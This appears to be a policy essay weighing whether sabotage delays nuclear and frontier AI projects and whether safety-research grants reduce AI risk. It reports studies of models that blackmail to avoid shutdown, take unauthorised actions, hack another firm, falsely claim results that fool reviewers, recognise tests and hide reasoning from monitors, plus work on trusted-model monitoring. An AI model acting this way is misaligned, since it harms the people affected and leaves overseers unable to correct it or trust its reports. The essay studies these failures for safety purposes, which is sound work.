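In a Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer hypothesizes that a state's response to an attack depends on how advanced its nuclear programme is. A state that has barely started may decide that rebuilding is too expensive. A state that is partway there may give up or become more determined. One that has mastered the whole process may speed up, since it can rebuild quickly and powerful people at home have a stake in the programme. Syria, Iraq and Iran roughly fit these three descriptions, but three countries are too few to confirm the pattern.

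### Iran after the killings and the strikes

Assassins killed several Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012. Ramberg judged that these killings, like those in Iraq, had no material effect on the programme.

Iran expanded its nuclear work soon after later attacks. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led the country's earlier research on nuclear weapons, was shot dead in November 2020. Within days Iran's parliament passed a law that ordered higher enrichment and threatened to restrict inspections. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz, and within a week Iran began enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade, for the first time. The attacks were not the only cause, since parliament had already been considering the law and Iran wanted leverage in talks about sanctions. Even so, these events are better evidence than Stuxnet that covert action can strengthen resolve.

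In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites and killed more than a dozen scientists, and the United States then bombed the three main sites. Reuters' *Sneak Bombings, Murdering Scientists Delay but Not Stop Nuke Development* (2025) noted the widely held view that such attacks can delay a programme but cannot stop a determined effort to build a bomb. President Trump said the American strikes had "obliterated" the sites. An early American intelligence estimate put the delay at a few months, and the Pentagon later put it at one to two years.

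The strikes seriously damaged Iran's enrichment plants. But Iran then suspended its cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer verify what had happened to the most important material, about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%.

Before these strikes, Michael Eisenstadt of the Washington Institute, a think tank, predicted that Iran would try to rebuild in hidden or deeply buried sites and that further attacks might be necessary. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, so nobody will learn how quickly Iran would have recovered from the first strikes alone.

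### Why the record is hard to interpret

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, by Fuhrmann and Kreps, examines attacks on nuclear programs that states made or seriously considered between 1941 and 2000. It finds that states were more likely to attack if they thought the target state might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. Such a state may have been unusually determined all along, so an analyst could mistake its persistence for a reaction to the attack.

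Attacks can also look more effective than they are because of how states choose their targets. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes programmes that other states seriously considered attacking but left alone, including those of China in the 1960s, South Africa in the 1970s, Pakistan in the 1980s and North Korea in 1994. All four countries went on to build nuclear weapons, whereas Iraq and Syria, which were attacked, never did. The choice of targets may explain part of this difference. Iraq and Syria each had one vital site, while American officials held back from attacking China and North Korea partly because they feared the military consequences.

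Secrecy distorts the record further. Suppose states carry out ten secret operations and three cause long delays. If outsiders hear about those three and only one of the failures, sabotage appears to work 75% of the time instead of 30%. Sabotage can also appear less effective than it is, because engineers may blame a successful act of sabotage on faulty parts. Lindsay has since revisited Stuxnet and, according to the Hertie School's *Stuxnet revisited*, thinks it has influenced ideas about cyber warfare more than it influenced Iranian enrichment.

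Accidents avoid some of these problems. Fires and power failures are not aimed at the most determined or most vulnerable developers, so they give a fairer idea of how long repairs take. But they don't show how sabotage affects a developer's resolve, because developers don't see an accident as a threat.

### How quickly could an AI project recover?

Four differences between nuclear work and AI affect how long a sabotaged project would take to recover.

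| | Nuclear programme | Frontier AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Main product | Enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes months or years to replace | Model weights and code, which staff can copy |
| Spare capacity | Few spare reactors or centrifuges | Chips that normally serve customers, and chips for rent |
| Sites | Often one or two vital plants | Many data centres, though few can handle the largest training runs |
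| Owner | Usually a state | Usually a company, with investors and customers |

A fire or an act of sabotage can permanently destroy data that has no backup. In September 2025, a fire at a government data centre in South Korea shut down hundreds of public services and destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files that had no outside backup. AI developers routinely save copies of a model during training, so a similar fire might destroy only the work done since the last copy. However, each extra copy gives thieves another target, and a developer that keeps very few copies to prevent theft is easier to sabotage.

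A project could shorten the delay by moving chips from other work to research, even when an attack destroys a lot of hardware. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips for research and 40% to serve customers, and an attack destroys half of the research chips. The company could replace them by taking three-quarters of the chips that serve customers. Research would soon resume at nearly full speed, if the chips were suitable and well connected, but the company would lose most of its sales. A state project that cared more about winning than about revenue would find this choice easier.

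Replacing the chips would take longer. Iraq could not rebuild Osirak once France refused to help, and a Chinese developer that relied on smuggled chips might similarly struggle to replace them. An American company could buy more, though it might have to wait. Sabotage would therefore probably delay a developer longest if it had one very large data centre and an unreliable supply of chips.

An attack on a privately owned project could weaken it or harden it. Investors might withdraw and staff might leave. But a government might also take over the company's security, or the whole project, and close it to outsiders. French technicians and international inspectors had access to Osirak, but no outsider monitored the secret programme that followed. METR's staff at Anthropic and the assessors inside OpenAI now give outsiders some of the same visibility. If an attack led a developer to remove them,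 the public could lose its best source of warning about misalignment, while the project was delayed only briefly.

The leading AI developers also resemble the most advanced nuclear states in Braut-Hegghammer's hypothesis. They already have the knowledge and staff to rebuild, so there is a serious concern that sabotage could accelerate their work. With the invented rates used earlier, a permanent speedup of only about 8% would cancel the benefit of a three-month halt to all dangerous work.

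### Attacks on AI companies

Known attacks on AI companies and data centres have mostly disrupted services, with no clear effect on the development of frontier models. In January 2025 DeepSeek temporarily limited new registrations after what it called large-scale malicious attacks. It released improved models that March and May, so any delay to its research was probably short.

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drone strikes damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain and interrupted cloud services in the region. Amazon advised customers to move their work to its data centres elsewhere. An AI developer with suitable chips in several countries could also move its work, though a training run that needed an entire large data centre would be much harder to move.

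Neither case is a good test of sabotage against a frontier project. The attack on DeepSeek affected a public service, and the drones hit general-purpose cloud facilities far from the main American training sites. OpenAI's two voluntary pauses in 2026 interrupted frontier training more than any publicly documented attack has.

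## Does paying for safety research make AI safer in time?

A grant for safety research lowers the risk only if the research produces a method that works, developers use the method, and it keeps working on stronger models. The research also must not speed up dangerous AI as much as it speeds up safety. If each of the first three conditions has a 50% chance of being met once the previous one has been, only one grant in eight would meet all three. A funder might accept those odds, because one good method could make up for many failures, but would want to know where projects usually fail.

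### Training that carried over to new situations

The most detailed public evidence that safety research gets results comes from Anthropic. In 2025 its researchers put models from several developers into fictional dilemmas and found that some would, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several attempts to train this behaviour out of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers tested the model in situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

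| Extra training material | Amount (tokens) | Rate of misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| An AI resists temptation in situations like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar situations, but the AI also explains its ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| More examples of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

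The advice examples worked as well as the largest set of test-like examples, using about 1/28 as much material. They were also much less like the tests, because the person faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. The model trained on them also did best on a broader automated audit. Much of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%.

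In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not focus on blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Training on situations like the tests was less useful than the scores suggest. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. According to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on work at Google DeepMind, Sonnet 4.5 had also become much better at recognising tests. A funder who looked only at its blackmail score of 0% would have thought the problem was solved.

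Lindsey, writing from inside the same company, was less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey was describing what often happens, so his account is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some training carries over.

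Results from another developer, OpenAI, are closer to Lindsey's view. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents from earlier work by Tice and colleagues that portray AI as aligned or misaligned. The misaligned documents made the model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. In realistic chat and agent tests, which set of documents the model was trained on made little difference.

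The documents may explain some of the disagreement, since Anthropic wrote its own about a particular character and the reasons for that character's choices. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), working in a fellowship programme that Anthropic runs, found that two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values if each had first read documents about a different specification of how it should behave.

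### Will the methods work on stronger models?

Kutasov and colleagues experimented mainly on small and medium-sized models. Anthropic has used their techniques in every model since Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, but the researchers have no systematic evidence of how the techniques will work as models become more capable. They also do not expect the techniques to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. In the British government's tests, Claude Mythos 5, a later model, took unauthorised actions against real organisations.

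Developers often look for misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but this method already appears to be getting less effective. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. This is one reason his team now works more on methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

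In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025) thought most current models were fairly well aligned but was still very worried about future ones. If he is right, good results today are only weak evidence that research will make a superintelligence safe.

AI may help safety research keep up. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip and used the test scores to improve it. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. These methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had trained. The agents did no better when they started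 from the humans' ideas.

This is encouraging for funders who can find money more easily than senior staff. However, Chen and colleagues chose failures that existing tests can measure, and such tests may not exist for work on superintelligence. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes what can go wrong when success is harder to check. AIs sometimes claimed in their reports to have achieved something they had not, and reviewers believed them. This sometimes fooled even a reviewer who had been told to look for that kind of cheating.

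### Do developers use outside research?

Kutasov and colleagues work for Anthropic, which trains Claude, so their methods reached its products quickly. Opus 4.5 came out about six months after the Claude 4 models in which Anthropic had noticed the problem. That is fast for research, but at METR's latest growth rate, the length of the tasks AI can complete would roughly triple in that time.

Independent groups have to persuade a developer to use their work, and they seem to have been most successful with tests and investigations. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and their collaborators created two of the public tests that Chen and colleagues mention, one for deception and one for resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). According to Stan, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the company brought in two outside investigators, including Redwood, which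 relies on philanthropic grants.

The influence of safety methods developed outside AI companies is harder to trace. In 2023 Redwood tested ways for a weaker, trusted model to check the work of a stronger one that might be trying to cause harm. OpenAI now takes a broadly similar approach, using AI investigators to monitor its agents. But OpenAI's agents had just broken into another firm, so it would have needed better monitoring anyway. The similarity is therefore weak evidence that Redwood's work caused the change.

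Tests are probably easier to adopt than training methods because a developer can run them on a finished model. A training method has to fit into a process that outsiders cannot see, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that even other developers might get different results. Developers are also more likely to adopt a safety method if it is cheap and makes the product better, so the methods most likely to be adopted may also speed up AI development the most.

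### Safety methods that make better products

Training on human feedback is the usual example of this spillover. People choose the better of two answers from a model. Researchers train a second model to predict these choices, then use its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of them motivated by safety, showed that this method could teach an AI goals that are hard to write as a formula.

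The method also proved very valuable commercially. In 2022 OpenAI used it to train language models to follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, released later that year, relied on the same method.

Defenders reply that developers would soon have found the method without help from safety researchers. Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 paper, has argued that avoiding it would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and made later progress more abrupt. If either argument is right, safety research did less harm by speeding up AI, but it also deserves less credit for making models better behaved.

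#### From "safetywashing" to tests of agents

Ren, Basart and colleagues warned in *Safetywashing* (2024) that companies could present ordinary capability improvements as safety progress. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 benchmarks, then checked whether safety tests ranked the models in the same order. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings match, and a negative correlation means more capable models tended to do worse on the safety test.

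| What the safety test rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Good conversation, as judged by an AI | 79% |
| Answers that people prefer | 62% |
| Resistance to three kinds of jailbreak | −28% to −43% |
| Lack of knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks | −81% to −88% |

Scores on around half of the safety tests correlated closely with capability. Ren and colleagues advised safety researchers to focus on problems that would not go away as models grew.

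Later tests of AI agents found a weaker link. *PropensityBench* (2025) reported a correlation of only about 10% between a model's general quality and its safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models' scores on two knowledge tests with how often the models avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. The correlation was −44% for 21 models but only −16% for 40, and the second estimate was too uncertain to rule out −44%.

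Wang and colleagues also found that models from different developers differed in safety even when their knowledge scores were similar. Mistral Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85% of its decisions, compared with 1% for OpenAI's o3-mini. This fits the idea that developers' choices affect safety, though their models differ in many other ways. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, offers more direct support. It found that safety training had reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than general improvements in capability would predict.

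A funder can use these correlations to identify problems that are unlikely to go away on their own, but the correlations do not measure spillover. To measure it, researchers have to train the same model with and without a safety method and compare the results. Chen and colleagues did something close to this, and their best methods largely preserved general capability without being designed to raise it. A safer model can still bring in more revenue. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) lists privacy violations among the failures that the agents reduced, and customers would presumably pay for a model that better protected their private information. The developer could spend that revenue on more capable models.

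### When safer technology tempts rivals

Safety research can also backfire by making a dangerous technology safe enough to use. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models this as a race between two states. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, deploy a version of the technology that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version improves a state's chance of winning but also raises the chance of a disaster that would hurt both sides.

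In a simplified example with invented numbers, the cautious version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and the powerful one has a 25% chance, but using the powerful version makes the rival 50 percentage points less likely to win. If a state considers a rival's victory 30% as bad as a disaster, it would accept up to 0.3 × 50 = 15 percentage points of added disaster risk for that advantage. The powerful version adds 20 points, so the state chooses the cautious one.

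Now suppose safety research lowers the powerful version's risk to 15%. That is only 10 points above the current 5%, so the state switches to the powerful version, and the chance of disaster rises from 5% to 15%. The research would have reduced the chance of disaster only if it had brought the powerful version's risk below 5%.

The same research can lower the risk if the states are more hostile. If each considers the other's victory 60% as bad as a disaster, the advantage is worth 30 points, so the state would have used the powerful version from the start. The research then lowers the risk from 25% to 15%. Stafford and colleagues find that greater enmity never makes the race safer overall, but it does make safety research less likely to backfire, because the rivals are already taking the greatest risks.

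In the full model, the backfire requires several conditions:

- at least one rival must be holding back because the most powerful version is too dangerous;
- the improvement must be large enough to change that decision but too small to make the powerful version as safe as the alternative;
- the cautious version must be fairly safe and moderately effective, so that states would otherwise choose it.

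Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers could sometimes wait to share safety results until those results were good enough to reduce the risk substantially, or work on safer versions of less powerful technology.

This could happen in AI because developers sometimes hold back. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards. Better safeguards let such a run resume, which is good if they work but dangerous if they only look adequate. The model is less relevant to a developer that would continue whatever the risk, because any improvement then makes its work safer.

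### Funders who own AI shares

Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving expects $40 billion a year from AI wealth, which Stan says he compared to the yearly spending of four or five Gates Foundations. The money depends on Anthropic and OpenAI going public, which was still only planned when Berger spoke in early September 2026. Stan objects that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on how much those companies are worth.

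One danger is that donors will influence the work they fund. A donor whose fortune is in AI shares could lose money if a grantee showed that a leading model was unsafe, or if a campaign for a moratorium succeeded. Even if the donor never interferes, researchers may avoid subjects they expect the donor to dislike. The conflict of interest is clearest at the OpenAI Foundation, which funds safety work and owns a large stake in OpenAI.

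Personal ties can also create a conflict. In 2017 Coefficient Giving recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, and the funder's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The funder disclosed that two OpenAI researchers were its technical advisers. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to the sister of one of them, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Disclosure lets outsiders take such ties into account without removing them.

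Redwood depends on funding from Coefficient Giving, but so far this has not stopped it from publicly calling current AIs misaligned. This is evidence against overt censorship, though researchers may still avoid proposing some projects, and nobody can count those.

The other danger is that the money could disappear when AI share prices fall. A crash might force safety groups to dismiss staff just after an accident had shown why they were needed. Donors do have some reason to keep the shares, which should rise most if AI develops quickly, when safety groups need more money. A crash would also leave developers with less to spend on dangerous work. But a donor can get much of the benefit of holding shares and still protect grantees' salaries from a crash by guaranteeing several years of funding in advance. Government programmes such as Britain's also provide money that does not come from AI shares.

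Evaluators can face a similar conflict even when no donor is involved. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership. Goodfire is one of the four organisations that assess OpenAI's models from inside the company. An assessor that hopes to be bought has a reason to avoid upsetting the buyer, even if its staff are honest.

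### Measuring what another dollar does

In the race formula, a small grant changes the risk P by roughly

P(1 − P) × (rise in a − rise in s)

where both rises are percentages. Suppose that $100 million raises the rate of safety progress by 2% and the rate of dangerous progress by 0.5%. With the invented rates used earlier, the risk falls by about a third of a percentage point. If dangerous AI arrives at 0.9 a year instead of 0.2, the same grant lowers the risk by only about 0.13 points. A spillover above 2% would make the grant harmful in both cases.

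Nobody has measured these percentages, but funders and developers could measure several things that determine them:

- **Results that needed the money.** A funder could choose by lottery among applicants who are close to the cut-off, then compare what the winners and losers achieve. With so few researchers in the field, this might take years to give a clear answer.
- **Use by developers.** With each new model, a developer could list the outside methods it used, when it first adopted them and how the model behaved without them.
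- **Performance on stronger models.** Researchers could apply an unchanged method to each new model in a series, using secret tests and checking how often the model recognises them.
- **Spillover.** A developer could train two copies of a model, one with the safety method and one without, and estimate how much extra compute the less capable copy would need to catch up.
- **Risk compensation.** Evaluators could record whether a developer responded to a safety improvement by releasing a model sooner or relaxing another safeguard.

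Outsiders cannot run most of these comparisons on frontier models without a developer's help. Donors could ask for that help when they pay for joint research, and governments and investors could write it into their contracts.
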